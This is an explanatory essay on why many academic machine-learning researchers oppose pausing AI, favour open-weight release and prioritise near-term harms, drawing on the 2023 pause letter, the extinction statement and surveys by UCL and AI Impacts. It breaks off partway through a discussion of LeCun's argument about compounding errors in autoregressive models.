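# Why many academic machine-learning researchers oppose pausing AI, favour open source and put near-term harms first

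## What is the position, and what debate does it belong to?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. It underlies chatbots, image generators and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued publicly about how dangerous the technology may become and what to do about it. Many academic machine-learning researchers share a position in this debate. They doubt that AI will transform the world soon, oppose a pause in its development, want developers to release models openly, and put the harms AI already causes ahead of speculative catastrophes.

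The position is a tendency among researchers, without a manifesto or members. In surveys, academics disagree about much of it, and a researcher can easily hold two of the beliefs and reject the rest.

### What each belief amounts to

One reason some researchers doubt that AI will soon be highly consequential is that they expect current methods to fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The threshold varies between writers. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), AGI means systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about something narrower, systems that do better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

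Other researchers doubt that AI's effects will come quickly. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity, it is powerful and useful for almost everything but slow to spread and still under human control. They emphasise diffusion, the passage of a technology into everyday use, which can lag far behind its invention. People who hold this view can still be very impressed by the models. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on Normal Tech, the site that grew out of their work, describes AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research as "advancing very rapidly".

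Open release can mean publishing only a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, which is said to have "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source licensing, has a stricter definition of full open source. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough. Meta's Llama models, probably the best-known open-weight family, do not meet this standard, as The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out. In everyday argument, "open source"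 usually means open weights, and most of the dispute is over marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Near-term harms are the damage that AI systems already do or could do with their present abilities, such as fraud, biased decisions, disinformation, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Putting near-term harms first is a claim about priority, and people who hold it can still worry a good deal about AI. For example, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed a much-publicised warning of extinction within five years. But he also wrote that AI was already causing harm, that many of its risks were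 real, and that end-of-the-world talk had made matters worse.

The pause these researchers oppose is a halt, for a set time or until the world meets some condition, to training models above some level of capability. Proposals usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) did much to popularise the term. It is a statement from 1,171 employees of AI companies who feared that AI systems might soon do the research that produces better AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean governing when developers within a jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*,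 compares pacing to flattening a curve, in that development should go faster when security and resilience are in good order and slower when institutions cannot keep up. He also concedes that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

Ordinary regulation sets conditions on how companies behave, for instance by making them disclose training data, submit to audits or pay for damage their products cause. Complying may slow a company down, but unlike a pause, such regulation isn't meant to slow development. A researcher can therefore oppose a pause and still want a great deal of regulation, as several of the best-known critics of the pause letter do.

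### How the beliefs lean on one another

Doubt that AI will have drastic consequences soon supports the rest of the position. If the systems that could cause a catastrophe are decades away, helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a loan is probably more urgent than working on how to control those systems. Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them, but how much that matters depends on what the model can do. If models' capabilities stay modest, open release risks little and immediately benefits students and small companies. A pause would delay AI's benefits to gain time to prepare, and that time is less useful the more remote the danger is.

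Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, made this last inference in Seoul in October 2026. According to a Korean press report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he rejected calls to slow development, arguing that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over.

There is some evidence that these opinions are correlated. In Field's survey, respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that people could always switch off a misbehaving one. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Wanting AGI soon is not the same as thinking it is far off, so these respondents seem to share confidence in human control as much as doubt about progress. The sample was small, only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, and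 none of the nine statements he put to them concerned open release.

A person can also hold each of the other beliefs without the doubt. The Open Source Initiative argues for openness on the grounds of autonomy, transparency and the benefits of shared improvement, without relying on any forecast about AGI. Someone who expects very powerful AI might favour open weights even more strongly, fearing that a handful of companies would otherwise control it. A person may also expect AGI within a few years and still think regulators should put the people AI is hurting today first.

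Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI and supports pacing its development, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), the software-engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis agreed that the pause letter had correctly identified several risks, including loss of control, but objected that a halt at the level of OpenAI's newest model would mainly give that company's competitors time to catch up.

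Doubting that AGI is near also doesn't commit a researcher to the other three beliefs. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still want companies to stop building ever larger models because of the labour, data and power that such models already consume or concentrate. So evidence that AI is advancing faster than the doubters expected weakens the case for the other three beliefs without settling any of them.

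### Two documents from 2023

The debate took its present shape in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, issued *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

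Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The proposal also included ordinary regulatory measures: new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It expressly exempted most AI research. In its accompanying answers, the Future of Life Institute repeated that research in general and products already on the market could continue, and that the pause would affect only the few companies able to train such models.

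Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's threshold was vague because nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the early signatories, though it admitted that pranksters had added some names in the first days.

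The second document, *Statement on AI Risk*, asked for much less. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, a law or a treaty. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and to let experts who took the most severe risks seriously see how many others did.

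Because the statement was so modest, it attracted a broad range of signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, although the March letter had asked their companies, among others, to pause. So did many senior academics, including Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Barto of Massachusetts, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people were already feeling. A signature on the statement shows concern about extinction but, unlike one on the March letter, does not show whether the signatory would support a pause.

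Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote a sharp early reply to the March letter, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter's first footnote had opened by citing their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known informally as "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that enforced transparency and held companies accountable for what their products put out. The statement is hard to classify as opposition to a pause, because it did not argue that companies should keep training larger models. It objected to the letter's framing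 and rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run".

### The groups inside universities

Academics who are sceptical about catastrophe fall into at least two quite different groups. One consists of engineers and theorists who think the danger is overstated because they think the technology is misunderstood. It includes Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In an interview reported in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and the industry's talk of slowing down "theater". He welcomes open-weight models because firms would rather run AI in-house than pay OpenAI or Anthropic for it. The group also includes LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three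 who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Ethics and fairness researchers argue more from distrust of the companies than from confidence in the engineering. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru, who founded the independent research institute DAIR, and Mitchell are among the most prominent. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused technology executives of marketing faulty systems as all-knowing while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Jordan and Gebru can agree that talk of extinction serves the companies, but she mainly wants to hold those companies liable, while he largely criticises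 bad engineering and bad economics.

Academics who work on catastrophic risk make up the third group. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He signed the March letter, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Future of Life Institute consulted both men while drafting the letter. They and Hinton are as eminent as anyone on the sceptical side, which is reason enough not to treat scepticism as the view of academia as a whole.

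Most machine-learning researchers don't publish on AI safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 6,442 of them, about 6 per cent, dealt with either subject. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in such subjects, so the share in the field at large is presumably lower. Among the 6 per cent, more than four in five collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. This division is partly a result of the method, since Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keyword, and half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both vocabularies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) shows how much the choice of definition can affect the results. It counts social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly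 as a frontier-safety problem, and acknowledges that the sorting of research on race is therefore "partly true by construction".

Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is rarer in journals than in newspapers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score about 3,500 safety and ethics papers for how far each engaged with the other field. About 95 per cent did not engage substantively. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, more of them from ethics than from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether it was deliberate. A paper on facial-recognition error rates, for example, may have no reason to discuss extinction. Roytburg and Miller even say that the moratorium proposed in 2023 had broad support in both communities, despite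 the protest from Gebru and her co-authors.

Affiliations make the groups even harder to separate. Strictly speaking, an academic machine-learning researcher publishes on machine learning and works mainly at a university or public research institute. Jordan and Bengio qualify. LeCun held a chair at New York University while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he now leads his own company, AMI Labs. Mitchell also works for a company, and Hinton spent a decade at Google while holding his post in Toronto. Kasirzadeh, who signed the extinction statement as an assistant professor at Edinburgh, now lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. The people whom newspapers present as speaking for academia, on either side of the argument, are therefore a poor sample of academic researchers.

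## How many academic researchers hold these views?

None of the main surveys of AI researchers covers all four beliefs or includes a question about a pause. The available answers suggest that most researchers worry more about present harms than about extinction, and that most favour open models. Most also seem to doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, although about half think AGI is inevitable. They are split on how fast development should go. The two largest surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

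### Who answered

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of the two surveys, run by a team at University College London (UCL). The team collected 43,325 papers from 2020 to early 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before any journal has reviewed them. The papers were in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language, and had 165,226 authors between them. The team emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

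The survey opened on 20 June 2024 and ran for about a month. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent is based on the 7,595 invited people who started it. The team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which left 4,260 people, or about 4.3 per cent of those invited.

The sample is largely academic, with 77 per cent of respondents working at universities or research organisations. It also extends beyond machine learning to scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Respondents listed 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in China.

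AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, ran the other large survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, after a trial showed that payment clearly raised the response rate. They received 2,778 replies, from 15 per cent of the working addresses. These respondents are closer to the core of machine-learning research than those in UCL's survey, but they include many people in industry. To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents.

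### Doubts about AGI

In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or specify a date, so someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree. Those who disagreed may still think AGI is possible.

The doubters' strongest evidence is a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up means building larger versions of existing systems with more data and computing power. This result is compatible with UCL's, because a researcher can think that AGI will certainly come but that it needs ideas nobody has had yet.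 Respondents weren't asked how long those ideas might take, which could be two years or fifty, so the 76 per cent figure is limited evidence about timing.

AI Impacts did ask when researchers expected "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question was about when this would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, considerably earlier than in the previous wave. So the typical respondent in 2023 didn't expect such machines within a decade, but thought them possible.

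These dates depend heavily on wording. Other respondents were asked a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. The form of the question also mattered. The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 17 years away when people had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed future dates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such large effects are a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. They also mean that people can cite these results to argue either that researchers expect AGI soon or that they don't.

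### What they worry about

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54 per cent of UCL's respondents said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two roughly equal and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. In a 2023 government survey that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 28 per cent of the British public thought the risks greater. When the UCL respondents had to choose from a list of possible bad effects on people's lives, 77 per cent picked misinformation, 65 per cent the use of personal data without consent and 59 per cent cybercrime.

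The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. No worry dominated. The table lists some of the categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
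| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk, which they round to 3 per cent, a "corrective" to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. The figure is certainly low, but it depends on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. "Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI systems will act in line with human values and remain under human control. Most people who fear extinction are afraid of losing that control. Adding existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment gives 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably a little lower, because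 some answers fell into more than one category and not everyone in these categories was thinking of a catastrophe.

Karanam similarly concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting, most of which she did herself, involved subjective judgement. She also notes that more people worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI than explicitly about existential risk.

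The largest category, misuse, is also hard to classify as a near-term or long-term concern, because Karanam found that few of the people who worried about it described a specific case. Someone who wrote "bad actors" may have been thinking of telephone scams or of an engineered virus, and only scams are clearly a near-term harm. The answers also show little support for the particular priorities of AI ethics researchers. Respondents named bias only slightly more often than existential risk, although 8 per cent of women named bias, compared with 4 per cent of men.

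AI Impacts found a similar ordering with a different method. Grace and colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios and asked respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, each reached 73 per cent. When the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh. Every scenario was rated as deserving at least substantial concern by more than 30 per cent of respondents.

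In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72 per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17 per cent were pessimistic. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites this poll and a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In the 2022 survey, 36 per cent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

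### Three per cent and five per cent

Headlines about the two large surveys seem to contradict each other. According to press reports on the AI Impacts survey, researchers give AI a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. In an article on the UCL data, Karanam answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not".

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent. According to Grace and colleagues, 58 per cent of respondents gave it at least 5 per cent, 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent and one in ten gave it at least 25 per cent. Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

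UCL asked for a single greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and is nearly certain that faked videos will mislead voters at the next election. Asked for her greatest worry, she may well name the videos. She would then belong to both the 97 per cent in UCL's data and the 58 per cent in AI Impacts' data. In principle, all of UCL's respondents could put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent even though only 3 per cent named it as their greatest worry.

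So we can infer little from the 3 per cent about how many researchers take extinction seriously, or from the 5 per cent about what they think deserves attention first. The combination is still odd, because almost anyone who ranked risks by multiplying probability by damage would put a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction at the top. Perhaps many respondents don't hold their 5 per cent very firmly. They may also care less about distant events, or prefer to worry about problems they know how to work on.

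One answer in AI Impacts' data fits the last of these explanations. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with very advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and some 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. So people who accept that the problem is real make roughly the same claim about priorities as the sceptics.

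### Open models and the speed of development

Most of UCL's respondents agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open-source" undefined because its meaning is contested, and they warn that the answers depend on how each person understood it. Some may have been thinking of open weights and others of the Open Source Initiative's much stricter standard. The statement also didn't mention any drawbacks, so a researcher who likes openness in general could agree with it and still want an exception for a model that helps people make weapons. A majority also thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, which may partly explain the support.

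There is less direct evidence on how many researchers oppose a pause than on how many hold the other views. The closest question in UCL's survey was whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Only 29 per cent agreed and about 40 per cent disagreed, according to Tech Brew. Researchers who oppose a pause are therefore probably not mostly people who want AI developed as fast as possible. But disagreeing is a very mild position, which someone content with the present pace could easily hold.

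AI Impacts came closer. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how fast AI would have to advance worldwide, over the following five years, for them to be most hopeful about humanity. Respondents were to assume that a change of pace would apply to every project alike. The answers were:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
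| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 38 per cent wanted faster progress and 35 per cent wanted it slower. So 65 per cent did not want any slowing, even under the assumption that nobody would cheat. The 5 per cent who chose "much slower" are probably too low an estimate of support for a pause. The six-month minimum in the March 2023 letter is a tenth of the five-year period in the question, so a signatory could reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower". But a person who wanted slower progress might still reject a pause as unworkable. Support for a pause among these researchers could therefore lie almost anywhere between a few per cent and somewhat more than a third.

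There is better evidence that researchers want other kinds of restraint. In AI Impacts' survey, 70 per cent thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Two thirds of UCL's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who wanted more regulation, as the American public did, despite being much more optimistic about AI.

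### How far to trust the surveys

Critics of the AI Impacts survey mostly object that its questions encourage alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read them and refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, objecting that the questions raised the possibility of extinction without specifying how it would happen.

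Dietterich's objection that people were made to assume such machines will exist applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but not to three others, each put to a different group. In those, respondents were asked for the probability that AI advances, or humans' inability to control advanced AI, would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The medians were 5, 10 and 5 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, since "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean many things. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction.

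AI Impacts has also attracted suspicion because it has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the funding went to paying respondents, to make the sample less biased.

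A more serious doubt concerns the 85 per cent who didn't answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. Grace has several replies. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few left when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

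This last check is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who did not take part because they rejected the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent possible consequences of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests that objectors of this kind could make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, though she doubts there are that many.

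If 10 per cent of non-respondents were objectors who would all have put an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5 per cent would fall from 58 to about 53 per cent. If one in six non-respondents were objectors, the same proportion as among the twelve, the share would fall to just below half. The claim that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or more is therefore slightly fragile, but the finding that a large share of them do is much more secure.

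People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In a study by other researchers, which Grace discusses, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who meant one in a million would presumably have typed 0 or 1 per cent, and because respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the others. Her argument is reasonable, but as far as her reply shows, nobody has tested AI researchers by showing them such odds first.

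Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out in Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would probably have revealed more concern about present harms. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

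O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty and diversity. The first criticism seems fair, and Grace herself says the numbers are rough guesses. The second seems less fair, because disagreement is among AI Impacts' most prominent results, and 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

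Grace considers UCL's method weaker in most respects. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she compares its response rate of about 4 per cent with her own survey's 15 per cent, and objects that UCL didn't report any effort to reduce or measure the bias from people not replying. She also notes that the team excluded 20 per cent of completed surveys and calls its choice of population "not transparent". The March 2026 paper explains in detail how the team gathered its sample of authors, so that last charge is hard to sustain. Her other objections stand, though O'Donovan and colleagues do say that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer them, and warn against reading too much into the results. They defend their response rate by comparing it with the 8 per cent in a similar survey of AI scientists.

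The AAAI survey is small, and one of its other results is hard to interpret because the question was lopsided. It found that 77 per cent of respondents thought building systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" was more important than pursuing AGI directly. Few people are likely to argue for an unacceptable profile, and someone could sensibly want both AGI and an acceptable profile.

All of this evidence is weaker now because it is old. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that UCL had conducted its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI Impacts collected its answers even earlier. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the group had run its survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

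### Is the position typical?

"Typical" could mean that most academic researchers hold each belief, or that most of them hold all four. The surveys partly support the first claim. Putting near-term harms first and favouring open models both seem to be majority views. Doubt about AGI also seems to be a majority view if it means doubt that current methods will suffice, but only a quarter of UCL's respondents denied that AGI is inevitable. A majority may well oppose a pause, but respondents to these surveys were not required to say whether they did.

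Academics are probably no more likely than people in industry to hold these views, though. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk, 3 per cent, was about the same in universities and in industry. Grace checked AI Impacts' 2023 data and found that both groups gave extinction-level outcomes a median probability of at least 5 per cent. On two points, researchers in firms were closer to the stereotype of the academic sceptic than academics were. O'Donovan and colleagues found that they were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4).

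The second claim is much stronger, and separate percentages can't establish it. Suppose that 70 out of 100 researchers favour open models and 60 oppose a pause. As many as 60 could hold both views, if every opponent of a pause also favours open models. But if all 30 researchers who don't favour open models oppose a pause, only the other 30 opponents hold both views.

The same reasoning works for any number of beliefs. If the shares of people who hold each of *n* beliefs are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then the share who hold all of them is at most the smallest *p*. It is at least

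*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1),

or zero if that number is negative. The lower limit comes from adding up the people who lack each belief, (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + …, and supposing that no one is in two of these groups.

Applying this formula to the survey results requires some generous assumptions. The calculation uses the 76 per cent of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. It counts the 65 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents who didn't want slower progress as opponents of a pause, and the 97 per cent of UCL's who named something other than existential risk as putting near-term harms first. It also assumes that "most" means 60 per cent for open release, and that all four figures describe the same population. The figures add up to 298 per cent, which is less than 300, so the lower limit on the share of researchers who hold all four beliefs is zero. The upper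 limit is 60 per cent. If the beliefs were statistically independent, the share would be about 29 per cent.

If support for open release rose to 70 per cent, the guaranteed overlap would be only 8 per cent. If four beliefs were equally popular, at least 87.5 per cent of researchers would have to hold each one to guarantee that at least half held all four.

How far the overlap exceeds the minimum depends on whether the beliefs go together. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The opposite should hold if doubt about AGI were what made people oppose a slowdown. Doubters were more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (10 per cent against 2 per cent). At least in this sample, then, researchers who doubted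 AGI tended not to be the ones enthusiastic about rapid development. This fits the team's first listed finding, that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

Looking at each person's answers together is a better way to find out whether a position is typical. In 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard did this for 2,352 AI scientists' perceptions of risk and benefit, using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 20.6 per cent of the scientists were in a positive group, 9.5 per cent in a sceptical group and 28.8 per cent in a group that Bao and her co-authors called ambiguous. Almost none were indifferent. The largest group, at 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

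## Why do many of them doubt that current methods will soon match people at most tasks?

The 76 per cent of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI may have had different reasons. Sceptics have argued in print that errors build up over a long answer, that text leaves out the physical world, that models need a lot of data, and that tests make models look more able than they are. Some also remember earlier AI booms that ended badly. LeCun has made several of these arguments in public for years, so they can be compared with what has happened since.

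### Errors that build up

Most of the arguments are about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Researchers call this "autoregressive" generation.

LeCun thinks the procedure has a flaw that training cannot remove. In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained that every new token has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that probability is *e* for every token, and the errors are independent of one another, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

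(1 − *e*)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He had shown the same formula at MIT in July 2023. According to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on that talk, he concluded that autoregressive models "can not be fixed to become factual".

Even a system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a flawless answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1 per cent, and about every 700 if it is 0.1 per cent.

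The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the system can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption", but the assumption about recovery probably matters most.

Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the system redo whatever it rejects. The chance that an accepted step is wrong falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 steps that chance falls to 36 per cent, so an imperfect checker only postpones the decline. With a perfect checker there is no decline, because every accepted step is correct, and the system needs about 101 attempts to complete 100 steps.

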